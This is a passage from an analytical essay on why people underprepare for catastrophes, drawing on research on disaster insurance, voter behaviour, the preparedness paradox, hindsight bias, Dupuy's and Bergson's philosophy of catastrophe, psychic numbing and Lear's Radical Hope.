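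Much of this evidence comes from asking people how they would respond to imaginary storms, and behaviour in real ones has not always matched. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. The first, Bertha, missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina. Dow and Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect when the second, Fran, followed, and did not find one.

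It can also be hard to tell complacency from good judgement. Hertwig and Wulff mention that North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, and that most South Koreans now shrug them off. South Koreans may have learned correctly that a missile test is not the start of a war, or they may have become used to a danger that still exists. The absence of a war over those 36 years is consistent with either explanation.

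### Does a first disaster cause overreaction?

How people respond to repeated floods is a poor guide to how they respond to something new. In *Virgin Versus Experienced Risks*, Kousky, Pratt and Zeckhauser (2010) classify risks by whether they have happened before and whether people think about them.

| | Few people think about it | People think about it |
|---|---|---|
| It has never happened | Virgin risk, such as a car crashing into one's living room | Contemplated risk, such as a heart attack for somebody who has never had one |
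| It has happened | Neglected risk, such as an asteroid exploding over Siberia, as one did in 1908 | Experienced risk, such as flu |

Kousky and colleagues conjecture that people overreact when a virgin risk, one nobody had considered, occurs and underreact when an experienced one does. After a virgin risk occurs, a perfectly rational person might raise its probability from 0.01% to 1%, but they think real people might raise it to 5%. They argue that people find an increase from zero enormous but barely notice an equally large increase from 5%. The first occurrence also makes an event much easier to recall, while the third adds little.

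Their main evidence is house prices around St. Louis after the great flood of 1993. In areas that engineers expected to flood about once in 500 years, where sellers didn't have to disclose the risk, prices fell by 2–5% on average, even for houses that had stayed dry. In areas expected to flood about once in 100 years, many of which had just been under water, prices hardly changed. Buyers there already knew about the risk, and those with mortgages had to have flood insurance, so prices may have already reflected the risk before the flood. The researchers reply that buyers still had good reason to rethink the risk. The 1993 flood was much worse than any earlier one, the risk was growing, and two centuries of records are far too short to measure how often a once-a-century flood happens.

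Gallagher's results do not fit this conjecture very well. The typical county in his data had three large floods in 18 years, so flooding was clearly an experienced risk, yet insurance purchases jumped after each flood. House prices and insurance may measure different things, since one worried homeowner can buy a policy but can't change prices across a street. Kousky and colleagues call their idea a conjecture and ask for laboratory tests.

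If Kousky and colleagues are right about new disasters, people do take a danger more seriously once it is real, but they don't necessarily see it accurately. They may go from ignoring it to exaggerating it, and they may misremember how worried they were beforehand, which is a form of hindsight bias. However, most existential risks are contemplated rather than virgin for anyone who has read about them, and Kousky and colleagues make no prediction about how people respond when a contemplated risk occurs.

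### Voters reward relief

Even if citizens learn from a disaster, their governments may not. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared disaster spending in American counties with their votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained about one vote for every additional $27,000 the government spent on disaster relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection or earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on the vote.

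Yet preparedness was worth far more than it cost. By their estimate, a 1% increase in preparedness spending, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage over the next presidential term by 0.105%. Since damage averaged $47 billion per term, the saving was about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Including benefits in later years, discounted for interest and for wear on the flood walls, raises the total to about $15. The 95% confidence interval for the $7.37 is wide, from roughly $1.60 to $13, though even $1.60 would be a good return. The figure is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the next project on its list might be worth less.

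Politicians seem to have spent money where it won votes. In the three years before the 1988 election, the federal government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar it spent on relief. Before the 2004 election it spent 5 cents, and most of that went to firefighting grants connected with terrorism.

Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters respond this way. Relief mostly arrives as payments to individuals, while a flood wall protects everybody at once. Television covers rescue efforts but not drainage. Voters might also fail to reward preparedness because it pays off under a later president, but projects that began and ended within a single presidential term won no votes either, which counts against this explanation. The most troublesome explanation is that nobody can see the damage that a flood wall prevented. A voter whose house stayed dry can't tell whether government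 work protected it or the weather was mild, whereas one who receives a relief cheque knows roughly how much worse off she would be without it.

Experience of disasters does not appear to make people more willing to fund preparedness. In research by the political scientist Michael Bechtel, reported by Washington University in St. Louis's news service (WashU, 2021), people who lived in fire-prone parts of California or on hurricane coasts were no more supportive of such spending than anybody else. Bechtel attributes Americans' reluctance to a lack of information about the benefits.

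Some evidence suggests that voters are not so short-sighted. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that voters want more money for both preparedness and relief, while legislators prefer relief. This doesn't necessarily contradict the election results. People can favour preparedness when asked about it and still not think about it when they vote, much as preventing extinction did better in surveys that asked about it on its own.

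### The preparedness paradox

When prevention works, nothing happens, and people may conclude that there was never any danger. This is called the preparedness paradox, and the standard example is the year-2000 computer bug. For decades, programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would read "00" as 1900 on 1 January 2000. Banks, power companies and governments spent several years fixing the faulty code. The work cost hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide. When the date arrived, very little broke, and many people decided the problem had been a hoax.

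Critics of the Y2K repair work have a better argument than the fact that little went wrong at New Year. Countries such as Italy and South Korea had done much less of this work than the United States or Britain, and many small businesses had also done much less, but neither group had much more trouble. The economist John Quiggin concluded that most of the money had been wasted or misdirected, and that for many systems it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever failed.

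Defenders reply that the countries that did little had less to repair, because they relied less on old custom-built software, and that they benefited from corrections software companies had already made for everyone else. More importantly, engineers could check whether the fault was real before the new year by setting a system's clock forward and watching it fail, and many did. Some faults still got through, including one that made a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculate the ages of pregnant women and give more than 150 of them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome.

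Both sides are probably right about different systems. A payroll or banking network that failed its test clearly needed repair, while checking every office computer in advance probably cost more than it saved. The dispute can be settled only because the tests and the comparison between countries provided evidence besides the outcome. Without such evidence, people could use the paradox to justify any expense, because nothing happens after they guard against an imaginary danger either.

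Protection can also make a later disaster worse. Kates noticed that flood-control works reduced damage to existing buildings but encouraged people to build more on the flood plain. Each year without a flood made it look safer to build there.

### What COVID-19 taught

The COVID-19 pandemic came after plenty of warnings. In their 2010 chapter, Kousky and colleagues gave avian flu as an example of a risk that newspapers discussed and officials were already preparing for. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Britain's official register of national risks had long put pandemic influenza near the top. Many governments therefore believed a pandemic was fairly likely, but they still lacked enough masks, tests and hospital capacity.

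The previous pandemic, the swine flu of 2009, had not helped, because it turned out milder than health officials had feared. Europeans could have taken it as a near miss, but the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe treated it as a false alarm and in 2010 accused the authorities of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money.

South Korea is the best evidence that people learn from disasters. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus much deadlier than the one that causes COVID-19, caught the country unprepared, and secrecy and poor infection control led to panic. Hertwig and Wulff note that South Koreans responded to COVID-19 quickly and forcefully while most other countries were still idle, and that many observers attributed this to the earlier outbreak. After MERS the government had changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests within days in an emergency.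 The change was still in force five years later, regardless of what individual citizens remembered. But an outbreak doesn't always have this effect. SARS killed 44 people in Canada in 2003, yet the auditor general found that Canada's public health agency had not been adequately prepared for COVID-19.

COVID-19 was a far larger disaster. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that it had caused about 14.9 million deaths, directly or indirectly, by the end of 2021. In response, the World Bank opened a Pandemic Fund in 2022 to help poorer countries prepare, and the US Congress created a permanent pandemic office in the White House. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a treaty on pandemics, but they left for later negotiation its most contentious part, on sharing dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them.

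The Pandemic Fund started with about $1.4 billion, far less than the shortfall in international funding, which the World Bank and the World Health Organization had estimated at about $10.5 billion per year. The United States also reversed much of its other preparedness work. By mid-2025 the White House pandemic office had little or no staff. That August the health department wound down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, the technology behind the most widely used American COVID-19 vaccines, and in January 2026 the country left the World Health Organization.

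This looks like Gallagher's insurance curve, with a sharp rise after the disaster and a decline within a few years. But forgetting and migration can't explain this decline, because nearly every adult alive in 2025 had lived through the pandemic. Many Americans had learned a different lesson from it than public health experts had hoped. They were angrier about lockdowns and vaccine mandates than about the lack of preparation, and they voted accordingly.

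## Why can a catastrophe seem impossible until it has happened?

The French philosopher Henri Bergson expected a war with Germany for much of his life, but was still astonished when it came. He was a boy when the Franco-Prussian War ended in 1871, and for the next twelve or fifteen years he, like others of his generation, thought another war would soon follow. Later, the war seemed to him "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible", as Dupuy quotes him in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*. The idea stayed abstract until he opened a newspaper on 4 August 1914 and read that Germany had declared war on France. It felt as if a creature of legend had left its book and sat down in the room. Though horrified, he was struck most by how easily something so terrible had become real.

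Bergson published this memory in 1932, and he may have misremembered what he had expected eighteen years earlier. But evidence from 1914 gives his account some support. The historian Niall Ferguson found that the prices of European government bonds in London hardly moved in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June, and fell sharply only in late July. Investors who thought a general war likely should have sold earlier, but those who didn't sell needn't have thought it impossible. Several recent crises between the great powers had ended without a general war, and investors may have found these near misses reassuring, as people do when hurricanes turn away.

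### Was *Hamlet* possible before Shakespeare wrote it?

Bergson also had a general theory of possibility, which he presented at Oxford in 1920 and published in the 1930s. In *Le possible et le réel* ("The Possible and the Real"), Bergson argues that the real event comes first and makes itself possible afterwards. Most people assume the reverse, that an event is possible first and then becomes real if nothing stops it.

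*Bergson on Possibility and Novelty* (Sinclair, 2014) separates two meanings of "possible". In 1500, *Hamlet* was possible in the sense that no insurmountable obstacle prevented it. Bergson accepts this but finds it trivial. He rejects the further idea that the play already existed as a possibility, waiting to be made real. To conceive of *Hamlet* in every detail is to compose it, so anyone who had done that would have been Shakespeare. When a journalist asked Bergson about the literature of the future, he similarly replied that if he could conceive of the great work to come, he would be writing it. Once a work exists, people project its image backwards and conclude that it was possible all along, which is why Bergson called the possible "the mirage of the present in the past".

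A new work can also change what people notice in old ones. After the Romantics, readers found romantic qualities in the French classics that nobody had singled out before. Bergson thought the Romantics had created these qualities retroactively. But Sinclair points out that Bergson's own words for this, which mean isolating and cutting out, suggest that the qualities were already there.

Sinclair's main objection is that Bergson proves less than he claims. Even if nobody could have conceived of a particular statue before the sculptor carved it, the marble could hold that shape and the sculptor had the skill to carve it. The statue was therefore possible in an ordinary sense that doesn't depend on anyone having thought of it.

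The theory also fits wars much worse than it fits plays. Anyone with a complete idea of a symphony has already composed it, but a war can be planned in detail without being fought, as the German and French general staffs had shown years before 1914. Bergson's own test was that people must be able to represent a possible event in advance, at least vaguely, and he had been imagining this war on and off for forty-three years.

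### Dupuy's diagnosis

Dupuy extends the theory from works of art to catastrophes, with some hesitation. He starts by observing that people can know a catastrophe is coming and still not believe it. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he gives the example of the many European Jews who refused to believe in industrial extermination even on the railway platform at Auschwitz. Primo Levi, who survived the camp, explained this with an old German saying that things that are morally impossible cannot exist. Dupuy's other main example is climate change, which scientists had described for more than a quarter of a century while governments did very little.

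Dupuy argues that a catastrophe becomes possible only when it happens. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some people said that the worst horror had now *become* possible, which implies that it had not been possible before. He concludes that the terrorists created the possibility along with the event.

The catastrophe then quickly comes to seem ordinary. According to Dupuy, less than a month after the World Trade Center collapsed, the American authorities had to remind citizens how serious the attacks were.

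If people prevent the catastrophe, it never becomes possible in this way. It still looks impossible, and the prevention looks pointless. This is the preparedness paradox, which Dupuy explains by how people think about time. He quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought it would be very unjust to mock alarmists afterwards for having been wrong, because their warnings may have prevented the catastrophe.

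Dupuy himself mentions the obvious objection that if an event happened, it must have been possible. The objection is correct. Everything the hijackers needed on 11 September already existed on 10 September: airliners, tall buildings, weak airport security and men willing to die. The attacks changed what the public believed was possible. We can replace "possible" with "believed possible" throughout Dupuy's argument and lose little, because prevention depends on what people believe beforehand. But the argument then becomes an ordinary psychological claim, and some of the evidence goes against it. Most of the people Coleman and colleagues surveyed gave human extinction a chance of at least 1%, and people don't usually give such answers about things they consider impossible.

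Dupuy could reply that these people know the number without believing it, and live as though it were zero. That may be true of many of them. Bergson, after all, also called the war probable. But if any failure to act can count as disbelief, it is hard to see what would show that Dupuy was wrong, because a person who believes in the danger but cares more about healthcare will behave much like one who doesn't believe in it.

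Bergson explained what he felt in August 1914 as nature's way of protecting people from paralysing fear, by making a sudden danger seem familiar. He compared his experience with that of the American psychologist William James, who felt delight rather than fear during the San Francisco earthquake of 1906. This explanation had nothing to do with Bergson's theory of possibility, which was about art. Dupuy connected the memory of the war with that theory. Simmons (2016), in *Reasoning the Disaster*, a sympathetic account of Dupuy's ideas, even introduces a passage of the theory as Bergson's comment on the outbreak of the war, although Bergson was talking about literature.

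### Knowing about a danger and expecting it

In *Catastrophes and Time*, Dumouchel describes the gap between what people know and what they do more simply, by distinguishing beliefs from expectations. Expectations are whatever a person's actions take for granted. Someone who sits on a chair expects it to hold, even if they have never formed an opinion about it. For Dumouchel, a catastrophe is an event that destroys the whole network of these expectations, so that people no longer know where they will sleep or what they will eat.

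He thinks the number of deaths matters less than we might suppose in deciding what counts as a catastrophe. Car accidents kill about 30,000 people a year in the European Union and 37,000 in the United States. The earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan in 2011 left around 20,000 dead or missing. Only the tsunami counts as a catastrophe, because people take car accidents for granted. If a year's accidents happened in one week, they would be a catastrophe too.

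Dumouchel's distinction fits Bergson's memory well, though Dumouchel isn't writing about Bergson or Dupuy. A Parisian in 1913 could sincerely call a war probable and still sign a ten-year lease. In signing, he took peace for granted, which may have been quite sensible, because someone who expects a war sometime in the next few decades still has to live somewhere. The war could therefore seem both probable and impossible without there being any puzzle about the nature of time.

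The distinction also helps explain why catastrophes come to seem ordinary. After an earthquake the world is different, so people form new expectations about it. Within months these are as automatic as the old ones, but people's beliefs may hardly change. Dumouchel notes that people often return to places struck by landslides or eruptions and start again as if nothing could happen there, though many have nowhere else to go.

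A catastrophe can be under way for years before the people living through it recognise it. Many Japanese villages grew quickly in the 1950s and early 1960s and invested in roads, schools and hospitals. In the late 1960s the young began leaving for the cities, and few came back. The older people who stayed could eventually see that their community had lost its future, but they couldn't say exactly when. Some might date it to the closing of the school, and others to something else.

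### Hindsight bias

Psychologists have another explanation for much of what Dupuy describes, called hindsight bias. Once people know an outcome, they tend to see it as having been more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in a series of experiments in 1975. In one, students read a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group didn't learn how the war ended, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same account with a final sentence stating the outcome, which was different for each group and false for three of them. All four groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

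| Outcome | Estimate by the group told no outcome | Estimate by the group told that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Learning an outcome raised the probability students gave it by about 15 to 23 percentage points, whether it was the true outcome (a British victory) or a false one. It also changed which facts in the account they thought relevant. In a further experiment, Fischhoff told people an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They couldn't ignore it, and overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

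In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues repeated this experiment with 890 participants and found the bias again. The average effect was about 0.6 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium-sized.

Hindsight bias can explain why a catastrophe, once it has happened, seems to have been possible all along. It can also explain why successful prevention looks pointless, because the bias applies even when no disaster occurs. People who learn that very few computers failed on 1 January 2000 will tend to think that this was always the likely result. Hindsight bias can explain both effects without assuming that an event creates its own possibility.

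The match isn't perfect. The students who read that the British had won still gave the other outcomes a combined probability of about 43%, so they didn't think the victory had been inevitable. Fischhoff also presented all four outcomes as possible from the start, so nobody in his experiment learned that something they had thought impossible had happened. In 1997 the marketing researchers Chezy Ofir and David Mazursky reported that a very surprising outcome can reverse the bias, so that people say they could never have foreseen it. The remark that the worst had "become possible" on 11 September sounds more like this reversal than ordinary hindsight bias.

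Hindsight bias operates only after people know the outcome, so it can't explain why they fail to believe in a catastrophe beforehand. It therefore doesn't undermine Dupuy's claim that people know without believing, which is the part of his diagnosis that matters most for prevention.

### Why Dupuy rejects the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the usual policy for dangers that scientists don't fully understand. In the version Dupuy quotes, a lack of scientific certainty must not delay effective and proportionate measures against a risk of grave and irreversible environmental damage, as long as the cost is acceptable. (He attributes this wording to the Maastricht Treaty, but it comes from a 1995 French law. The treaty mentions the principle without defining it.) Dupuy asks how measures can be proportionate to damage of unknown size, then makes three deeper objections.

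The precautionary principle treats uncertainty as a gap in knowledge that more research could fill, but Dupuy thinks that some uncertainty is permanent. An ecosystem may tolerate abuse for centuries and then collapse at a threshold that nobody saw. Small accidents early in the history of a technology can determine its whole direction. Nobody can announce the date when a financial bubble will burst, because investors who believed the announcement would sell at once. These are good reasons to distrust precise forecasts, but they don't justify less caution, because someone who can't tell where a threshold lies should stay further away from it.

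Dupuy also thinks that the principle relies too much on probability, which leaves out an important part of moral judgement. If two thirds of the balls in an urn are black, betting on black is right even if the next ball is white. But people judge a drunk driver who kills a child far more harshly than one who skids over an empty crossing, although both took the same risk. Philosophers call this moral luck. Dupuy believes that humanity's choices about technology are like the driver's, and that our descendants will judge them by how they turn out. He may be right about our descendants, but philosophers disagree about whether such judgements are fair.

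His most important objection is that people fail to act because they can't believe the worst will happen, not because they are uncertain, so removing the uncertainty would not help. He writes that before anyone talked about precaution, governments simply waited for the catastrophe. This is too sweeping, since governments paid for year-2000 repairs and asteroid tracking before either danger had done serious harm.

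Some of Dupuy's evidence also suggests a different cause of disbelief. He cites an English researcher's "inverse principle of risk evaluation", according to which a community recognises a risk only to the extent that it thinks solutions exist. He adds that taking these dangers seriously would mean questioning the whole idea of progress, and that people refuse to believe in the catastrophe because believing in it would be so disruptive. If so, they disbelieve because they don't like the available remedies, and a convincing remedy that required little disruption would do more to change their minds than a new theory of time.

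### Noah mourns tomorrow's dead

Dupuy illustrates his remedy with a parable by the German philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote extensively about nuclear weapons. Noah has grown tired of announcing a flood that never comes. One day he goes into the city in sackcloth and ashes, which only a man mourning his wife or child may wear. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. Noah replies that many have died, and that the dead are the people in the crowd. They laugh and ask when this happened. "Tomorrow," says Noah. He explains that by the day after tomorrow the flood will already have happened and nobody will be left to mourn, so he has come to mourn them today. He then goes home, washes off the ashes and returns to his workshop. That evening a carpenter comes to the door and offers to help with the ark, in the hope of making the prophecy false. A roofer turns up afterwards, once rain has begun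 to fall over the mountains.

Simmons points out that Noah speaks of the flood as something that will have happened, whereas an ordinary prediction says that it will happen. Dupuy wants people to look back on the present as Noah does, from a time after the catastrophe, and he thinks this makes sense only if the future is real and fixed.

Dupuy contrasts two ways of thinking about time. In "occurring time", the ordinary way, the future is a tree of branches. People choose among them, and a catastrophe they prevent is a branch they don't take. A warning in occurring time describes what will happen unless people act. Dupuy's example is a traffic report, which tells drivers where the jams will be so that some of them take another road. Nobody accuses the radio station of lying if the traffic then flows freely. He agrees that such warnings are coherent, but thinks people don't fear a catastrophe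 that is only one branch among many, because it doesn't seem real to them.

In "projected time", past and future form a loop with no branches. People act on the future they expect, and their actions bring it about. Dupuy's best example is French economic planning under Pierre Massé. The planners published a picture of the future that was attractive enough for people to want and believable enough for them to act on, and people's actions were supposed to make it come true. Dupuy uses the term "fixed point" for a forecast that stays true when people act on it.

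A forecast about a catastrophe is hard to keep true once people react to it. If people believe a warning and act on it, they prevent the event that would have proved it right. A forecast that all will be well also turns out false, because people then do nothing and the catastrophe happens. Dupuy compares the doomsayer to a fictional judge who kills people destined to commit crimes, so they never commit them.

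Dupuy's solution is to allow for an accident. The doomsayer should describe a future so repulsive and so credible that people act to prevent it, "barring an accident". Dupuy gives the accident a very small probability, ε (epsilon). The catastrophe then remains part of the future, the warning remains true, and people's efforts succeed with probability 1 − ε. He stresses that this fails if ε is exactly zero. He also insists that the accident is already written into the future, rather than simply being one of two possible branches. That future is partly indeterminate, like a quantum system in two states at once.

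### Does prevention need a loop?

We can get the same result from ordinary probability. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe that a forecaster announces, and *g*(*p*) the actual probability after people react to the announcement. The announcement is accurate if *g*(*p*) = *p*. Suppose that the risk is 20% without a warning, and that any warning makes people do everything they can, which reduces the risk to ε. If ε is 1%, the forecaster can announce 1% and be right. But if ε is zero, no announcement is accurate, because any warning eliminates the risk it announces, while announcing zero leads people to do nothing and the risk stays at 20%. This is the break at zero that Dupuy describes, and it appears here in an ordinary branching future.

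In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public forecast can allow for its own effects and still be accurate under fairly general conditions, mainly that people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. For example, if each percentage point of announced risk makes people reduce a 20% risk by one point, the forecaster should announce 10%, because the risk will then fall to 10%. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a small chance of accident can make deterrence work. Even if a government would never deliberately start a nuclear war, its enemies have reason to avoid a crisis that could lead to one by accident. Dupuy's comparison with quantum mechanics adds little to these explanations. Physicists accept that a particle can be in two states at once because the theory predicts the results of experiments, and Dupuy's comparison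 has no similar support.

The main difficulty is getting people to respond to a small probability, since many act only when a risk is high, even a risk of extinction. Suppose people ignore a 20% risk unless they are told it is at least 30%. The only accurate forecast is then 20%, which changes nothing. A forecaster who exaggerates and says 30% saves everyone but turns out to be wrong. Projected time seems to be an attempt to avoid this choice between honesty and effectiveness by having people treat a small probability as if it were part of a settled future.

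This would work only if believing the future is fixed motivates people to do more about it, and Dupuy gives no evidence that it does. They might well do less, since there is no point in building an ark if the flood is certain to drown everyone. And if communities recognise only the risks they think they can solve, a fixed catastrophe should be especially hard to believe in. People can also imagine looking back from the future without thinking it is fixed, as they do whenever they write a will or buy life insurance.

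Childs does not share these doubts. In *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’*, a 2025 review of the English translation of Dupuy's book on the subject, he finds little to criticise and thinks the theory could help break the paralysis over climate change. He asks only for a clearer account of the relationship between natural, human-caused and hybrid catastrophes. This is a bigger gap than he suggests. A war or a financial crash depends partly on what people expect, so it makes some sense to speak of a loop between expectations and events. Expectations do not affect an asteroid's path unless they lead someone to build a spacecraft to deflect it, and an impact was possible long before there were humans to believe in it.

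Even Anders's parable fits ordinary prevention better than it fits projected time. The carpenter wants to make the prophecy false, so he can't think that the future is fixed. Building an ark won't stop the flood, but it can make sure that somebody survives. Noah has shown him what he stands to lose and given him something useful to do, and either could be why he comes before the rain starts, while the roofer comes only after.

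## Can the impact of an unprecedented catastrophe be grasped in advance?

Günther Anders, who wrote the parable of Noah, thought people would fail to grasp what a nuclear war meant even if they knew it was coming. In "Commandments in the Atomic Age" (excerpted on the website Aphelis), he describes a growing gap between what people can do and what they can imagine. They can build a weapon but can't picture its effects. Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, discusses this as the "Promethean gap", after the Titan in Greek myth who gave humans fire. Anders thought feelings lag behind too, writing in 1956 that we can bomb hundreds of thousands of people but "cannot sufficiently mourn them or feel remorse" (quoted in Dawsey, 2026).

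Anders thought that the people in charge of the weapons had the same limitation as everyone else, and he didn't blame them for it. A general may know how many warheads he has and roughly how many people they would kill, but still have no real sense of what that would be like.

Anders was already writing about the end of humanity, so his idea applies to it directly. But he treats two different failures as one. The first was ignorance, which research later reduced. In 1956 nobody could have pictured one of the worst effects of a nuclear war, because scientists only worked out in the early 1980s that smoke from burning cities might block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. The second is our inability to mourn a hundred million people, which more facts wouldn't fix. It would also arise with a threat that people didn't create, such as an asteroid.

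### Numbness to large numbers

The biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi noticed this second failure in himself. He wrote that he would risk his life for one suffering man, yet could talk impersonally about a nuclear war that killed a hundred million: "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million." The psychologist Slovic (2007) quotes him in *If I look at the mass I will never act* as an example of psychic numbing, the tendency for feelings not to keep pace with a growing number of victims.

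Slovic compares it to the way people perceive light. Judged brightness grows more slowly than actual brightness, roughly according to the formula

perceived magnitude = (actual magnitude)^β

where β is less than one. In some experiments β is 0.5, so a light four times as strong looks only twice as bright. If feelings about deaths followed the same curve, which nobody has established, eight billion deaths would feel only ten times as bad as 80 million. Slovic thinks the curve should be straight if every life is equally valuable. He adds that it could reasonably bend the other way, with each further death counting for more, because very large losses threaten the survival of the whole group.

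In 1997 Slovic and three colleagues tested for numbness by asking people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a grant of $10 million. When 15,000 people were at risk, the median answer was 9,000. When 290,000 were at risk, it was 100,000. The implied price of a life fell from about $1,100 to $100. Someone who valued every life equally would have given the same answer in both cases, while someone who cared only about the proportion saved would have raised their answer from 9,000 to 174,000. The median of 100,000 lies between these, so people seem to have given some weight to both the number and the proportion of lives saved. They may also have reasoned that lives are cheaper to save when a disease threatens more people, in which case a higher target makes sense. Other researchers got similar results with questions about antilock brakes.

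A study by the social psychologists Elizabeth Dunn and Claire Ashton-James, described in the magazine Nautilus, suggests that people can stay numb to the scale of a disaster even when it is real. Participants who saw only a brief summary of a newspaper article predicted that the whole article would make them sadder if 10,000 people had died than if five had. But those who read about the deaths were not sadder about the larger number.

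In another experiment, some participants read that 15 or 500 people had died, while others saw a photograph of each supposed victim. According to the magazine's article, *The Death of Hundreds Is Just a Statistic*, the photographs changed how people reacted. Numbness may therefore be partly a response to numerals, which evoke little feeling, rather than a fixed limit on how much people can feel.

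Christopher Olivola, writing for the British Academy, argues that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they know of, so people in a country with few mass deaths struggle to tell large tolls apart. He and his colleagues found that people surveyed in India and Indonesia, where large disasters are more common, distinguished between large tolls better than those in Japan and the United States. Four countries are too few to rule out other explanations. But if Olivola is right, extinction is the hardest toll to grasp, because nobody knows of anything of similar size to compare it with.

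Slovic also relies on experiments in which people gave more to help one named child than to help many, but these have not replicated well. In one, people leaving a psychology experiment could donate some of their earnings to Save the Children. They gave far more after reading about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old in Mali, than after reading that millions faced hunger. Maier and colleagues found no such effect when they repeated the experiment in 2024, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of repeated studies. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a similar experiment with 2,003 Americans and found no difference in what people would give to an identified child and an unidentified one, according to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*. The grant experiment doesn't depend on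 these results, but they are a reason to be careful with the stronger claim that compassion collapses as soon as there is more than one victim.

### Experiences nobody can know in advance

The American philosopher L. A. Paul gives a different reason for doubting that people can judge an event before it happens. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have imagined without it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats her example of the durian fruit. People who hear that it smells like dead rats still don't know what it tastes like or whether they would enjoy it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on transformative experience, her main example is having a child.

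Paul also imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. *Transformative Experience*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, sets out her reasoning. To choose rationally, you need to know how good or bad being a vampire would be for you. That requires knowing what it is like, which you can know only if you have been one. Becoming a vampire might also change what you want, so that you would be glad of a choice that would horrify you now.

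Paul's argument doesn't apply very well to extinction, because it is about the value of living through something, and nobody experiences being extinct. The last generation would have experiences that people today may be unable to imagine. But most of the loss would consist of lives that never began and work that nobody finished, and the last generation could understand that loss only by reasoning about it, which people can also do now.

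Her argument fits civilisational collapse better. Someone who has always had clean water, hospitals and police may have little idea of what life is like without them, but can still know that it would be bad. *Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul, calls her argument from epistemic transformation fallacious and defends a more nuanced account of how people know what is valuable. People who have never starved can know that starving is worse than missing lunch, and people who have starved can describe it. It is harder to know how much worse it is. A government deciding what to spend on preventing a collapse needs to know whether it would be twice as bad as a severe pandemic or a hundred times as bad, and somebody who has never gone hungry could easily get that wrong.

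### When a way of life stops making sense

Some peoples have lived through the end of their way of life. The Crow, of the American West, organised their lives around hunting buffalo and fighting their neighbours. Near the end of the nineteenth century, with the buffalo gone, they gave up that life under pressure and moved to a reservation. Many survived, but their culture didn't, according to The New York Review of Books. In the late 1920s their chief, Plenty Coups, said that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground and they could not lift them up again, and that "after this nothing happened."

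In *Radical Hope*, Lear (2006) asks how anyone should face the possibility that their culture will collapse. He doesn't think Plenty Coups was merely describing depression. According to Normale News, Lear objects that this reading relies on our own sense of what is true and ignores the speaker's circumstances. A Crow warrior could show courage by planting a coup-stick in the ground in battle and refusing to retreat past it. Once there were no battles, he could still push a stick into the ground, but this no longer counted as anything. The Crow went on eating, working and raising children, but in Lear's view nothing they did could still count as success or failure in a Crow life.

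Lear explains this with the example of a restaurant. If the kitchen has run out of buffalo burgers, a customer can't have one. But if restaurants no longer exist, nobody can even *order* one, because nothing anyone says or does would count as ordering.

In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, Dreyfus (2009) replies that in both of these cases something becomes impossible, but people could still miss the burgers. He thinks a way of life becoming *unintelligible* is a deeper loss, and compares it to falling out of love. A man whose wife has died still understands why he loved her and wants her back, but a man who has fallen out of love may not understand what he ever saw in her. By this test, the old Crow life seems to have become impossible but not unintelligible, at least to Plenty Coups, since people whose hearts fell to the ground knew what they had lost.

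The Crow also had some warning. In 1857, when Plenty Coups was nine, he dreamed that the buffalo would disappear, and the dream helped his people prepare for a different life. They could foresee the event that would end their world, but not what a good life would look like afterwards. Lear's "radical hope" is the hope that there will be such a life, held by people who don't yet have the concepts to describe it. But Plenty Coups told the story of his dream some seventy years later, and hindsight may have made the dream seem clearer than it was.

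Lear thinks that every culture is vulnerable to this kind of loss. But a modern civilisation contains many ideas of a good life, and a collapse would not destroy them all equally. People could no longer be concert pianists or airline pilots, but they could still be good parents or brave neighbours. In that respect the Crow may have had more to lose, because so much of what they admired depended on two activities. Human extinction would leave no one to experience this kind of loss.

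Lear's argument, with Dreyfus's correction, best fits an existential catastrophe that people survive, such as a permanent totalitarian regime. People born under the regime might find the idea of self-government baffling, and so wouldn't miss it. Living through the catastrophe would then make its severity harder to appreciate, and people who lived before it would understand it best.

### Thirty days after your death

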